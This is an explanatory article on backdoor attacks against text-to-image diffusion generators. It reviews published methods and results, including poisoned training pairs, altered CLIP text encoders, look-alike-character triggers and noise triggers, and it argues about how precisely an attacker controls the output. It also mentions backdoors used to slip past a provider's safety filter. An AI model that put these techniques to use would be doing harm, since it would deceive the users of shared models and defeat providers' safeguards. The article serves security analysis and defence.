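# Backdoor attacks on image generators: how specific the attacker's control is and how that affects harm

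## What a backdoor in an image generator is

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the generator that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger, which may be a word, a character or a pattern of noise, makes the generator produce the target, which is what the attacker wants it to show. The generator otherwise works as its users expect. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that returns a car for "a photo of a car on a road" but a Chow Chow, a breed of dog, for "a photo of a beautiful car on a road". The trigger is "beautiful car" and the target is one particular dog.

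Researchers have built backdoors with many other targets, including a single stored picture, any member of a class such as "cat", and a black-and-white style. Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoor is more harmful when the attacker controls which particular person or object appears, rather than only its class. Whether they are right depends partly on how these generators work and on who activates the trigger.

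### From prompt to picture

Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. It is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) added random noise to training images in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the original remained. They trained a neural network, the denoiser, to estimate the noise in an image at any step. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly runs the denoiser and removes part of the estimated noise until a clean image remains.

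A prompt steers this procedure, which would otherwise produce random images like those in the training set. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into lists of numbers called embeddings. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The denoiser uses the prompt's embeddings through cross-attention, which gives each part of the unfinished picture a weighted mixture of them. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the weights come from correlations between the image features and the text. The word "dog" therefore tends to have the most influence where something like a dog is taking shape.

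Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, developed the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. To save computation they ran the whole process on a compressed version of the image, the latent code, and left it to a separate decoder to turn the finished code back into pixels. Their training procedure minimises this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

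Here $x$ is a training image and $y$ its caption. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into the latent code $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$. The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and $t$ for a step chosen at random, which sets how much of that noise goes in. The result is the noisy code $z_t$. In the formulation of Ho and colleagues, carried over to latent codes,

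$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so that early steps are mostly image and late steps mostly noise. The text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the caption into the embeddings $\tau_\theta(y)$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy code, the step and the embeddings, and returns its estimate of the noise; $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The double bars with their exponent give the summed squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over images, captions, noise and steps. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) has the short version: a mean squared error between true and predicted noise.

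The formula has no term for whether $y$ accurately describes $x$. If the training data pairs the words "beautiful car" with photographs of a dog, the network lowers its loss by predicting the noise whose removal leads back to a dog. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor through the training pairs. An attacker can also alter the text encoder, which is a separate component, so that it gives a triggered prompt the embeddings of a different prompt. The unmodified denoiser will then draw the different scene. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) did this to Stable Diffusion. In its leading example, replacing a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one made a prompt about boats on a lake produce an image of the singer Rick Astley.

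### Backdoors, jailbreaks and ordinary requests

An attacker who installs a backdoor has two aims that pull against each other. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that compares nine attacks, write them as a single quantity for the attacker to minimise:

$$\alpha L_{\text{text}}+\beta L_{\text{noise}}+\gamma L_{\text{utility}}$$

The first term is large when a trigger in the prompt fails to produce the target, and the second is large when a trigger in the starting noise fails to. The third is large when the altered model's images differ from the original model's on clean input. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ vary between attacks, and some attacks set one or more of them to zero. A model that showed a zebra for every prompt would have a small first term but a large third term, and users would quickly discard it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) includes a more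 selective backdoor among its test cases, in which the phrase "beautiful dog" produces a zebra.

*A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) uses "jailbreak" for adversarial prompts that draw inappropriate content out of a generative model. The user tries to get past the safeguards of a model that is unchanged since its developer released it. A backdoor requires somebody to change the model beforehand, and the person who later types the prompt may not be trying to get past any safeguards. Ordinary prompting involves neither a hidden change nor an evasion. A user asks for a picture of a president, for example, and the generator supplies one if it can and if its provider allows it.

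A backdoor can serve the same purpose as a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues mention that an attacker might use one to bypass a safety filter and generate offensive images. Unlike a jailbreak, the backdoor does this through a change to the model's weights. The term "backdoor" describes how the behaviour got into the model and doesn't specify who wants the image.

### Two ways in

The more direct route is to alter a model's weights and publish them. Huang and colleagues observe that many users start from open models because training a generator from scratch is expensive. Their attacker controls the training completely, uploads the result to a public platform and never learns what prompts the victims will type. The attacker Struppek and colleagues describe needs only the text encoder and a modest collection of prompts, and distributes the altered encoder through a look-alike web address or a malicious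 code repository. People who build on such an encoder usually leave it unchanged, so the attacker need not worry that further training will remove the backdoor.

The other route is to poison the training data. The attacker adds mislabelled examples to a collection, and someone else trains on it without knowing about them. Large training sets consist of image-text pairs gathered from the public internet, so an outsider can plant such examples there. This attacker does not edit the weights directly or control how the training runs.

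The term "poisoned data" can mislead, because most attacks on diffusion models that use poisoned data also change the training objective, which only someone who runs the training can do. Lin and colleagues tested one attack, BiBadDiff, that relies on mislabelled data alone and aims to put a fixed image patch in a corner of each triggered picture. By their automated count, the patch appeared in 34 per cent of triggered images, against 99.6 per cent for a rival method with control over training. They suggest that BiBadDiff did worse because their prompts were more complex than the simple template used in its original tests. But the poisoned model also passed only about 19 per cent of the checks on clean prompts, against about 85 per cent for the rival. It had largely stopped following any instructions, so the result is weak evidence about what a better-executed data attack could do. The evidence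 for the published-weights route is stronger, and most of the attacks that bear on output specificity (how narrowly the attacker fixes the target) assume that route.

### Who sets off the trigger

Suppose first that the attacker types the trigger. On a private computer, the backdoor gives the attacker very little, because someone who can secretly alter a model can also alter it openly and then ask for the picture. The backdoor is more useful when a company runs the tampered model on its website. The attacker can then type an innocent-looking prompt and get an image that the company would have refused to make on request. In both cases the attacker expects the image, and other people see it only if the attacker shares it.

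Much the same is true of a user who knows the trigger, perhaps because the attacker has shared it with acquaintances. The backdoor then works as a hidden feature. More people can produce the image, but none of them is surprised by it.

Most of the authors worry mainly about users who do not know about the backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe such users coming upon unexpected political or erotic content. For that to happen, the trigger must get into the prompt without the user realizing it. It may be a phrase that people type anyway, such as "beautiful car". Struppek and colleagues add that a tool for improving prompts could insert the trigger, or the user could copy a prompt from the internet that already contains it. If the trigger is a look-alike character, the user would not notice it in either case.

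Here the user is the first person exposed, and may be the only one. The attacker does not choose when the backdoor is triggered and may never learn that it was. Struppek and colleagues point out that a single violent or explicit image can distress some viewers, depending on their age, character and background. That harm to the user is immediate, but the image can damage the reputation of someone shown in it only if other people see it. A user who asked for a car and got a picture of a politician has no obvious reason to publish it, though an automated service that posts its output without review could do so.

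Even fewer people can activate a backdoor when its trigger is in the starting noise. The attack in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) uses a grey box in that noise as one of its triggers. People who only type prompts do not normally supply the noise, so they are unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident. To insert the trigger, the attacker needs control over the program that runs the model.

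### The measures

Five measures recur in the experiments.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that pass a test for the target. The test may be an image classifier or a yes-or-no question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can examine pictures, and the choice of test affects the rate.

Lin and colleagues introduced the preservation rate, which is the share of checks on the untargeted parts of the prompt that a triggered image still passes. If the prompt is "three black dogs on a beach" and the attack replaces dogs with cats, the checks cover the number, the colour and the beach. An image that gets two of these right scores 67 per cent.

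Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the picture the model produced and the picture the attacker specified, so zero means an exact copy. It suits a fixed-image backdoor, which returns the same picture every time, but has little meaning where many different pictures would count as a success.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), is a distance between two sets of images, computed from the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

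$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Backdoor researchers apply the measure mainly to images made without the trigger, where a low value means that the alteration has not spoiled normal output.

A CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. A higher score means the image matches the text more closely. Researchers compare triggered images with a description of the target, and clean images with the prompt itself.

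### The claim about the president

Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack, BadT2I, because its triggered images share a coarse class but show different instances, or particular members, of that class. They argue that this "reduces the harmfulness" of the backdoor, because a picture of a specific political figure, "perhaps a president", is more controversial and more likely to lead to "societal issues" than a picture of some "person". They therefore say a good attack should be "tailored", meaning aimed at one instance. Their own method adapts personalization, a way of teaching a generator a new instance from a few pictures of it.

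Neither passage cites a measurement of harm. The comparison appeals to common sense and is reasonable as far as it goes, but it combines two questions: whether the attacker can control the instance, so that the same recognisable individual appears in one new scene after another, and whether such control increases the harm. Tests on the images can answer the first, but counting successful images can't answer the second, because the harm depends on who sees the picture and what they make of it. The example also changes two things at once, since a president is both more specific than "person" and far more famous and politically charged. The Chow Chow in Huang and colleagues' illustration is just as specific as a president, yet hardly anyone would find it controversial.

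## Describing how specific the backdoor's output is

Before estimating the harm, an assessor should write down which parts of the image the backdoor fixes and which can still vary. "It replaces dogs" is too vague, because the replacement might be a single stored picture, one particular cat or any cat. A more useful description would be: "When the trigger appears in a prompt that mentions a dog, the model draws one particular pink backpack instead of the dog and follows the rest of the prompt." Huang and colleagues use the backpack example to illustrate their method.

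### The target as a distribution

Each run of a generator starts from new noise, so a full description of the target is a probability distribution over images, which covers every image that could come out and how likely each one is.

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, defined their targets this way. They put the trigger in the starting noise of models that take no prompt. On clean noise, such a model draws an image $x$ from its ordinary distribution $q(x)$. On triggered noise, it draws from a distribution that the attacker has chosen, $\tilde q(x)$. If the attacker wants a class $\hat y$, such as horses, then

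$$\tilde q(x)=q(x\mid\hat y),$$

which is the usual variety of horse pictures. If the attacker wants one fixed image, $\tilde q$ puts all its probability on that image.

A text-to-image model has a separate distribution for every prompt $y$, so the target distribution becomes $\tilde q(x\mid y)$. The levels of output specificity differ in what stays the same when the noise and the prompt change. A fixed-image backdoor keeps the whole picture the same, an instance backdoor keeps only the individual shown, and a class backdoor keeps only the kind of thing shown.

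These levels nest, since every picture of one particular cat is also a picture of a cat. A backdoor that reliably produces that cat will pass any sound test for cats in general, but passing that test doesn't show that the attacker can produce that particular cat.

Some targets fall between a class and an instance. Chen, Song and Li sorted photographs of faces by three yes-or-no attributes and aimed one attack at faces with heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile. That target is narrower than "face" but much wider than one person. Huang and colleagues exclude such sub-categories when they ask for a "tailored" attack. Strictly speaking, even "a president" is a class, because many people have held the office, and only a named president is an instance.

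Backdoors that change an image's style or shift its demographics don't fit on this scale, because they change one attribute and leave the subject alone. A style backdoor might turn every triggered picture black and white, while a demographic backdoor might change the proportion of women among the doctors a model draws. Any single picture of a doctor could have come from the clean model, so the demographic shift is visible only across many pictures.

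### One prompt at every level

Suppose a user types "a photo of a dog on a road" several times, and the prompt contains a trigger that the user hasn't noticed. The table shows what the generator would produce with different backdoors.

| What the backdoor fixes | What it leaves free | What the user sees over several runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | Nothing | The same picture of Mickey Mouse, with no dog and no road |
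| A patch of the image | Everything outside the patch | Various dogs on roads, with the same small picture in one corner |
| An instance | Pose, lighting and surroundings | The same pink backpack on various roads |
| A sub-category | The individual and its surroundings | Various Chow Chows on roads |
| A class | The breed, the individual and its surroundings | Various cats on roads |
| A whole description | Anything the description doesn't mention | Various white teapots, with no dog and usually no road |
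| An added object | The dog and the road | Various dogs on roads, each with a zebra |
| A style | Subject and scene | Various dogs on roads, always in black and white |
| A tilt in proportions | The content of any one picture | Ordinary dogs on roads, but far more of one breed than usual |

A single image may not show how specific the backdoor's output is. If the user sees a cat on a road, the target could be that particular cat or cats in general, and only more images can show which. The prompt also has to vary, because the same cat would appear every time whether the backdoor targets that cat or always returns the same picture. *BlackMirror* (2026) uses a similar comparison to detect backdoors, looking for objects, patches or styles that the prompt doesn't mention and that keep appearing when the prompt changes.

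The difference between a fixed image and an instance matters even when both show a recognisable figure. The Mickey Mouse backdoor can return only a picture the attacker already had, whereas a backdoor that controlled the character as an instance could put him into scenes nobody had drawn.

### Three published classifications

Chen, Song and Li distinguish three targets: a class that the model was trained on, a class from outside its training data, and a single image. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, their examples were horses, handwritten eights and a picture of Mickey Mouse. Horses and handwritten eights are both classes, so they differ mainly in whether the clean model could already draw them, not in how specific they are. The clean model already draws horses, so the backdoor only lets the attacker decide when it does, whereas drawing handwritten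 eights is an ability that the backdoor adds.

TrojDiff describes its Mickey Mouse target as "one specific instance", meaning one exact image. It has no category for an individual who appears in new scenes, which is understandable because the models it attacks can't be given a description of a scene.

Lin and colleagues, whose benchmark also covers text-to-image models, divide backdoor targets into five types: fixed image, image patch, object added, object replaced and style added. The patch can cover part of the image or lie faintly over all of it. They proposed the "object added" type and adapted existing attacks to show it was possible, for example by turning one dog into three. A single method can be used for several types of target, as with BadT2I, which appears under three. None of the five types covers demographic skew, although Lin and colleagues cite work on planting bias.

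Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the third classification in *Tuning Just Enough*. They attacked Stable Diffusion 3 and defined each target as an edit to the user's prompt. The backdoored model behaves as if the user had typed the edited version. The attacker can replace the whole prompt with one fixed description, replace an object, add a style or replace an action. In the action tests, "pointing" became "holding", "touching" or "kissing". The prompt about the dog on a road contains no action, so an action-replacing backdoor would have nothing to replace.

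The paper presents the four types as different levels of "semantic control", but these levels refer to which part of the scene changes, not how narrowly the attacker determines the result. All five replacement objects (cat, bird, sunglasses, cup and banana) are classes. The paper grades them by how closely each resembles a dog, which is separate from specificity.

When the target is an edited prompt, the output can be only as specific as the new words and the model's knowledge allow. For example, "a cat" produces a class, while the name of a celebrity the model can already draw may produce an instance, as in the Rick Astley example from Struppek and colleagues. The "whole prompt" and "object" types can therefore each include both classes and instances.

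The "object replaced" type used by Lin and colleagues has the same gap. Its five attacks include BadT2I, which targets a class, and two versions of Huang and colleagues' method, which targets an instance. Lin and colleagues gave all five the same task, replacing a dog with a cat, and had GPT-4o check whether each picture contained "any cat", so a picture of the wrong cat would pass. *Backdoor Sentinel* also puts an attack that turns dogs into zebras and one that turns them into a "dog-toy" learned through personalization in a single "Object" category. An assessor who reads that a backdoor replaces an object still has to find out whether the replacement is always the same individual.

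Lin and colleagues use "model specificity" to mean how well a model performs the attack when the trigger is present, which can add to the confusion. Their measures include the attack success rate and the preservation rate. A backdoor that turned every dog into a random cat and kept the rest of the scene would score very well on both, although its output specificity would be low. A high "specificity" score in their benchmark is therefore not evidence that the attacker controls the instance.

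### How much of the prompt survives

A backdoor's target can be narrow or wide whether or not the image keeps the rest of the user's prompt. Among narrow targets, the pink backpack keeps the road from the prompt, while the stored picture of Mickey Mouse keeps nothing. Among wide targets, "any cat" keeps the road and "a white teapot" discards it. The exception is a target that fixes every pixel, which leaves no room for anything the user asked for.

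The experiments in *Tuning Just Enough* suggest that replacing the whole prompt can require altering more text encoders than replacing one object. Chen, Jeong and colleagues had to alter all three encoders to replace the whole prompt reliably, with a success rate of 98 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when they altered only the two CLIP encoders. To replace an object, they needed to alter just one encoder, with a success rate of 100 per cent. They used different automated tests for the two types of attack, so the 98 and the 100 are not directly comparable. The whole-prompt target, a white teapot, is hardly more specific than the object target, a cup, so the additional changes were probably needed to override the rest of the prompt.

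The published labels don't reliably show what happens to the rest of the prompt either. Lin and colleagues classify an attack by Struppek and colleagues as "object replaced", even though it loses nearly all of the original scene. The assessor should record what happens to the rest of the prompt separately, with the preservation rate if someone has measured it.

### One target or several

An attacker may also want to choose between targets after releasing the model. In *Tuning Just Enough*, a single trigger doesn't allow this. After release, the attacker can still insert the trigger into a prompt but can't change the model, so the trigger always leads to the target planted with it. One way to get a choice is to plant several targets in advance, each with its own trigger.

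Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, tested how many such targets one model can hold. They prepared 500 pairs of concepts, such as sunglasses to be replaced by a sandwich, and divided them among eight simulated attackers, who altered the same model one after another. When there are many planted associations, they interfere with each other. Training pulls related words towards incompatible pictures, and eventually even ordinary prompts give distorted results.

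The paper's own method, Hydra, largely avoided this. By human judgement, it succeeded in 98.8 per cent of triggered images with 50 pairs and 97.5 per cent with 500, while the method of Struppek and colleagues fell from 74 to 63 per cent. The human figures are rough because they come from 100 images per model, each judged by one person, but an automated count based on CLIP also put Hydra at about 95 per cent with 500 pairs. The comparison with rival methods is less secure, because the results table gives one of them, EvilEdit, exactly the same figures on three different datasets, which looks like a mistake.

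Wang and colleagues call these backdoors "concept-specific", referring to the concept the user asks for. The trigger for sunglasses is meant to work only in a prompt about sunglasses, and a different trigger can turn the same sunglasses into something else. The condition that activates the backdoor therefore belongs in the assessor's description alongside the target. The output need not be specific. If the target is a sandwich, any sandwich will do. Sample images show the rest of a complex prompt largely intact, although Wang and colleagues don't report a preservation rate.

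An attacker who plants five hundred targets can choose among them, but can't add more after releasing the model. For example, a backdoor planted to show one politician can't show another who becomes prominent a year later. If an attack did let the attacker change the target after release, the assessor should record that separately from specificity, because it is a further kind of control.

An assessor who has found one target also should not assume that it is the only one, or that one person planted them all. Wang and colleagues also planted backdoors with Hydra and then altered the same model with five other attack methods in turn. The Hydra backdoors still worked in 89 per cent of triggered images. A public model that several people have modified could therefore contain backdoors from attackers who don't know about one another, and each backdoor needs its own description.

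## Methods that produce a fixed image, a class or a style

How specific a backdoor's output can be depends largely on what the attacker uses to define the target. If the attacker trains the model on one stored picture, the output is that picture. If the attacker uses a collection of pictures or a phrase such as "a cat", the model can generate any member of the class. The methods below were not designed to show one individual in different scenes, but a method that defines its target in words can do so if the generator already associates a name with that individual.

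### Before diffusion models

Researchers first planted backdoors in two older kinds of generator: autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and GANs (generative adversarial networks), which turn random noise into an image in a single pass. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, credit Salem and colleagues with the first such attack, a 2020 method called BAAAN. According to Chen, Song and Li, the attacker pairs a triggered input with a chosen picture and trains the network to produce that picture from that input.

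That approach doesn't carry over directly to diffusion models, because the denoiser learns to estimate noise one step at a time and is never trained by comparing a finished picture with a target. To make the model produce a target, the attacker has to change every step of the process that turns noise into a picture.

### TrojDiff

TrojDiff gives the model a second place to start. An ordinary diffusion model begins with noise from $\mathcal N(0,I)$, a normal distribution in which every pixel has mean zero and variance one. Chen, Song and Li draw the triggered noise from $\mathcal N(\mu,\gamma^2 I)$ instead, with

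$$\mu=(1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger image, such as a picture of Hello Kitty, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the random noise remains. The result looks like static with a faint Hello Kitty in it.

The model then has to learn a path from this static to the target. During training, the noised version of a target image $x_0$ at step $t$ is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\mu+\gamma\epsilon).$$

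The first term is what remains of the target image $x_0$, which fades as $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The second term is the triggered noise, which grows stronger as the image fades. It is the sum of the trigger's contribution $\mu$ and random noise $\epsilon$ scaled down by the factor $\gamma$. At the last step, the image is almost gone and $x_t$ is approximately $\mu+\gamma\epsilon$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 makes $\mu$ zero and restores the ordinary formula.

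The training loss stays the same. The denoiser receives ordinary images with ordinary noise and target images with triggered noise, and it must estimate $\epsilon$ in both cases. It learns to turn ordinary noise into ordinary images and triggered noise into the target.

How specific the target is depends only on which pictures the attacker uses as $x_0$. If the attacker uses one picture, every sample of triggered noise produces that picture, but if the attacker uses many pictures of horses, the random part $\gamma\epsilon$ determines which horse appears. When Chen, Song and Li completely removed the randomness from the area covered by a square trigger, a grey patch remained in the corner of the finished pictures. They explain that the model can't turn pixels that never vary into varied output.

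The tests of the three targets used models of the original diffusion design, DDPM, trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. The table gives averages over two triggers, with the score of real test pictures of the target class in brackets.

| Target | Measure | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class in the training data (horses; smiling faces with heavy make-up and a slightly open mouth) | Attack success rate | 84.7% (90.0%) | 94.65% (89.62%) |
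| A class outside it (handwritten eights) | Attack success rate | 99.55% (99.43%) | 99.45% (99.59%) |
| One image (Mickey Mouse) | Mean squared error | 0.0000125 | 0.000138 |

The result for horses looks weakest, but the classifier recognised only 90 per cent of real horses. On CelebA, the triggered faces passed more often than real ones. Chen, Song and Li take this to mean that the generated faces are closer to the training pictures than new photographs are. Handwritten eights are easy to recognise, whether real or generated. The gap between 84.7 and 99.55 per cent is therefore poor evidence that an unfamiliar class is easier to plant than a familiar one.

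A high success rate can also hide a loss of quality. Chen, Song and Li report a second measure, attack precision, which is the share of generated images that fall within the spread of real pictures of the target class. For the eights on CIFAR-10, precision was 75.4 per cent, close to the 77 per cent for real handwritten eights. When they switched to DDIM, a faster way of generating images, the classifier still found an eight in nearly every image, for a success rate of 98.15 per cent, but precision fell to 64.95 per cent.

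The backdoored models reproduced the single image almost perfectly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the errors in the table correspond to a typical difference of about 0.4 per cent of the black-to-white range on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 per cent on CelebA. A viewer would be unlikely to notice either difference.

Chen, Song and Li suggest that a whole distribution is harder to learn than one image, which is plausible because the model must store the variety within a class. They use this to explain a difference in the quality of clean images, not in the success of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the FID of clean images (lower is better) was 4.61 after the single-image attack, 4.72 after the horse attack and 4.80 after the attack with eights, compared with 4.60 for a model that had the same extra training without a backdoor.

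The CelebA results point the other way. The single-image attack had the highest FID of the three attacks, at 5.80, compared with 5.65 and 5.55 for the class attacks. All three were slightly better than the clean model, which had an FID of 5.88. These differences are too small and inconsistent for an assessor to assume that a class target will leave more visible damage than a fixed image.

To produce the target, the attacker needs a modified sampler as well as triggered noise. The sampler is the program that runs the denoiser and removes the estimated noise, and TrojDiff changes it to account for $\mu$ at every step. A user who runs the same model with ordinary noise and an ordinary sampler sees only ordinary pictures. As with other noise triggers, people who only type prompts are unlikely to activate the backdoor. Chen, Song and Li are more concerned about other models that train on synthetic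 pictures, since an attacker could use the backdoor to fill those models' training sets with unsuitable pictures.

### BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion

BadDiffusion, the method in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, also puts its trigger in the starting noise, but it works with an unmodified sampler. Its targets are fixed images. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) reuses several of them, including a hat, a shoe and a cat. The cat target is one stored picture, so it is much narrower than a backdoor that replaces dogs with cats, even though both targets might be labelled "cat".

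VillanDiffusion extends this kind of attack to more models and samplers. Some samplers add fresh randomness at each step. Others, usually faster, follow a fixed course once the starting noise is set. Chou and colleagues show mathematically that the correction for the trigger must be twice as large for fixed-course samplers. BadDiffusion teaches the model only the smaller correction, so it fails on those samplers. One sentence in their ablation study reports the opposite for DDIM, but this is probably a slip because it contradicts the derivation.

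The choice of sampler therefore matters when testing a suspect model, because a backdoor that does nothing under one sampler may work under another. Chou and colleagues also attacked latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images, and score-based models, a related family that adds noise on a different schedule. They also tested inpainting, in which the model repairs a damaged part of a picture.

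Their most relevant experiment for a person typing prompts puts the trigger in the caption. They altered the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and left its text encoder alone, using the training loss

$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^{*}_t,t,c')\big\|^2.$$

In the first term, $x_t$ is a noised training picture and $c$ is the embedding of its caption. In the second term, $x^{*}_t$ is a noised copy of the target picture and $c'$ is the embedding of the caption with the trigger added. Because the target picture stays the same while the caption in $c'$ changes across examples, the model lowers its loss by ignoring everything in the caption except the trigger.

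With a fixed-image backdoor, the attacker can choose any picture, including one that no prompt could describe exactly, but the user's words then have no influence on the result. In these experiments, the targets were one picture of a hacker and one of a cat.

Because the text encoder stayed the same, the method also depended on how much the trigger changed the caption's embedding. When the change was slight, the model produced the target about equally often for triggered and clean captions, so the backdoor would be unlikely to stay hidden. Chou and colleagues use "specificity" to mean how closely the output matches the chosen picture, measured by mean squared error, so a good score in their experiments is evidence only of accurate copying.

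### Changing the text encoder

The attack by Struppek and colleagues leaves the denoiser alone and changes what it receives. They train a copy of the text encoder to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(p^{*}),\,\tilde E(v\oplus g)\big),$$

where $v$ is a prompt from a collection $X$, $v\oplus g$ is the same prompt with the trigger $g$ in it, and $p^{*}$ is the target prompt. $E$ is the original encoder, $\tilde E$ is the altered copy, and $d$ measures how far apart two embeddings are. A second term keeps the embeddings of clean prompts where they were.

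The target is thus a piece of text, either a complete description that replaces the user's prompt or the same prompt with one element changed. The attacker can change the prompt by adding a style, an object or some other attribute. Struppek and colleagues made pictures black and white, attached attributes to the word "male" so that only prompts containing it changed, and made one celebrity's name produce pictures of another.

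A text target can therefore be as narrow as a named person, but only if the generator can already draw that person, as it can Rick Astley. The generator doesn't associate any name with a private citizen's face or a newly designed logo, and changing the encoder doesn't teach the denoiser to draw either. Struppek and colleagues point out that a backdoor fails for the same reason if the generator can't draw its target, for instance because the developers removed that subject from the training data.

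They also found that parts of the original prompt sometimes survive an attack meant to replace all of it. In some examples, they had to insert more than one trigger character to remove the last traces. Attacks that add an attribute sometimes fail on subjects with a very distinctive appearance. For example, the generator may not change a celebrity's looks much.

Struppek and colleagues argue that a success rate doesn't describe well how this kind of backdoor behaves, so they use sample images and similarity scores. The similarity scores for whole-prompt targets declined as the number of backdoors in one encoder rose to 32, but the CLIP scores and samples still showed the intended content. The number of backdoors hardly affected attribute targets.

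They also moved an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search system. When they entered the same query with each of the 32 triggers, the system returned images close to the corresponding target prompts. Because the system retrieves images instead of generating them, this confirms that the backdoor controls the meaning of the text, while another component determines the picture.

### Changing the denoiser

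Zhai and colleagues object that an attack on the text encoder has limited power over the image because it leaves the diffusion process untouched. Their method, BadT2I, alters the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of its attacks puts a small picture in the upper left corner of every triggered image, which would be difficult to achieve through words alone. They tested this attack with pictures of a landscape, a simple smiling face and a letter M.

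For this target, Zhai and colleagues paste the small picture onto training images, and the model learns to reproduce it. For objects and styles they use a frozen copy of the original denoiser as a teacher. If the aim is to replace dogs with cats, the backdoor part of the loss is

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{dog, trigger}})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\text{cat}})\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed picture of a cat with noise added, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the original denoiser, kept frozen. The altered denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a dog caption containing the trigger and is trained to match the original's estimate for a cat caption. A style target works in much the same way, except that the original receives the user's caption with words such as "watercolor painting" added.

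The loss trains the altered model to draw whatever the original would have drawn for "cat". The original draws many different cats, and nothing in the loss favours one over another, so BadT2I produces different instances of the same class. Huang and colleagues criticise this, but the method was designed only to produce a cat, not a particular one.

Two observations suggest that the model had learned to replace the concept of a dog with that of a cat. When Zhai and colleagues used the word "puppy" with the trigger, the model drew a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training. They also used cross-attention to map where the trigger influenced the picture most. With the dog-to-cat target, it mostly affected the nose, whiskers and ears, where a cat differs from a dog. With a patch as the target, the influence was strongest on the patch, and with a style it spread over the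 whole picture.

The small pictures appeared in 97.8, 88.5 and 98.8 per cent of triggered images. Object replacement succeeded less often, at 65.8 per cent for dogs replaced by cats and 73 per cent for motorbikes replaced by bicycles. The black-and-white style succeeded in 75.7 per cent, oil painting in 64.9 and watercolour in 60.1.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion is more vulnerable to changes in pixels than to changes in meaning. The model also learned the patches in about a quarter of the training steps the other targets needed, which supports their conclusion. But a different classifier judged each target, and a patch that looks the same every time is easier to recognise than a watercolour style, so some of the gap between 98.8 and 60.1 per cent may come from the classifiers.

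EvilEdit (2024) also changes the denoiser but doesn't train it on examples. It calculates new values for the cross-attention weights that process the prompt, so that the trigger phrase has the effect another phrase had before the edit. The version that takes a text target has the same limit on precision as Struppek and colleagues' attack. The attacker can redirect the model to "a cat" or to a person it can already depict by name, but can't add a new individual with this edit.

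Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested EvilEdit with an object as the target. It succeeded in 100 per cent of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 46 per cent on SDXL, a larger successor with two text encoders. The success rate of Struppek and colleagues' method hardly changed, from 99 to 98 per cent, while that of Huang and colleagues' personalization attack dropped from 92 to 6 per cent.

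The 46 and the 6 are weak evidence that attacks on the denoiser transfer badly to newer generators such as SDXL. They come from one object target per generator, and the researchers who reported them were presenting a rival attack. Their results table also lists the same number of altered weights for both generators, even though SDXL's denoiser is about three times as large. That may be a copying mistake, or the older attacks may not have been properly adapted to SDXL.

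### Generators with several text encoders

Newer generators often combine several text encoders, which could make an attack on only one less effective because the others still pass on the user's original request. But according to Chen, Jeong and colleagues, an earlier method, TWIST, turned dogs into cats in FLUX, a generator with two encoders, by altering only one.

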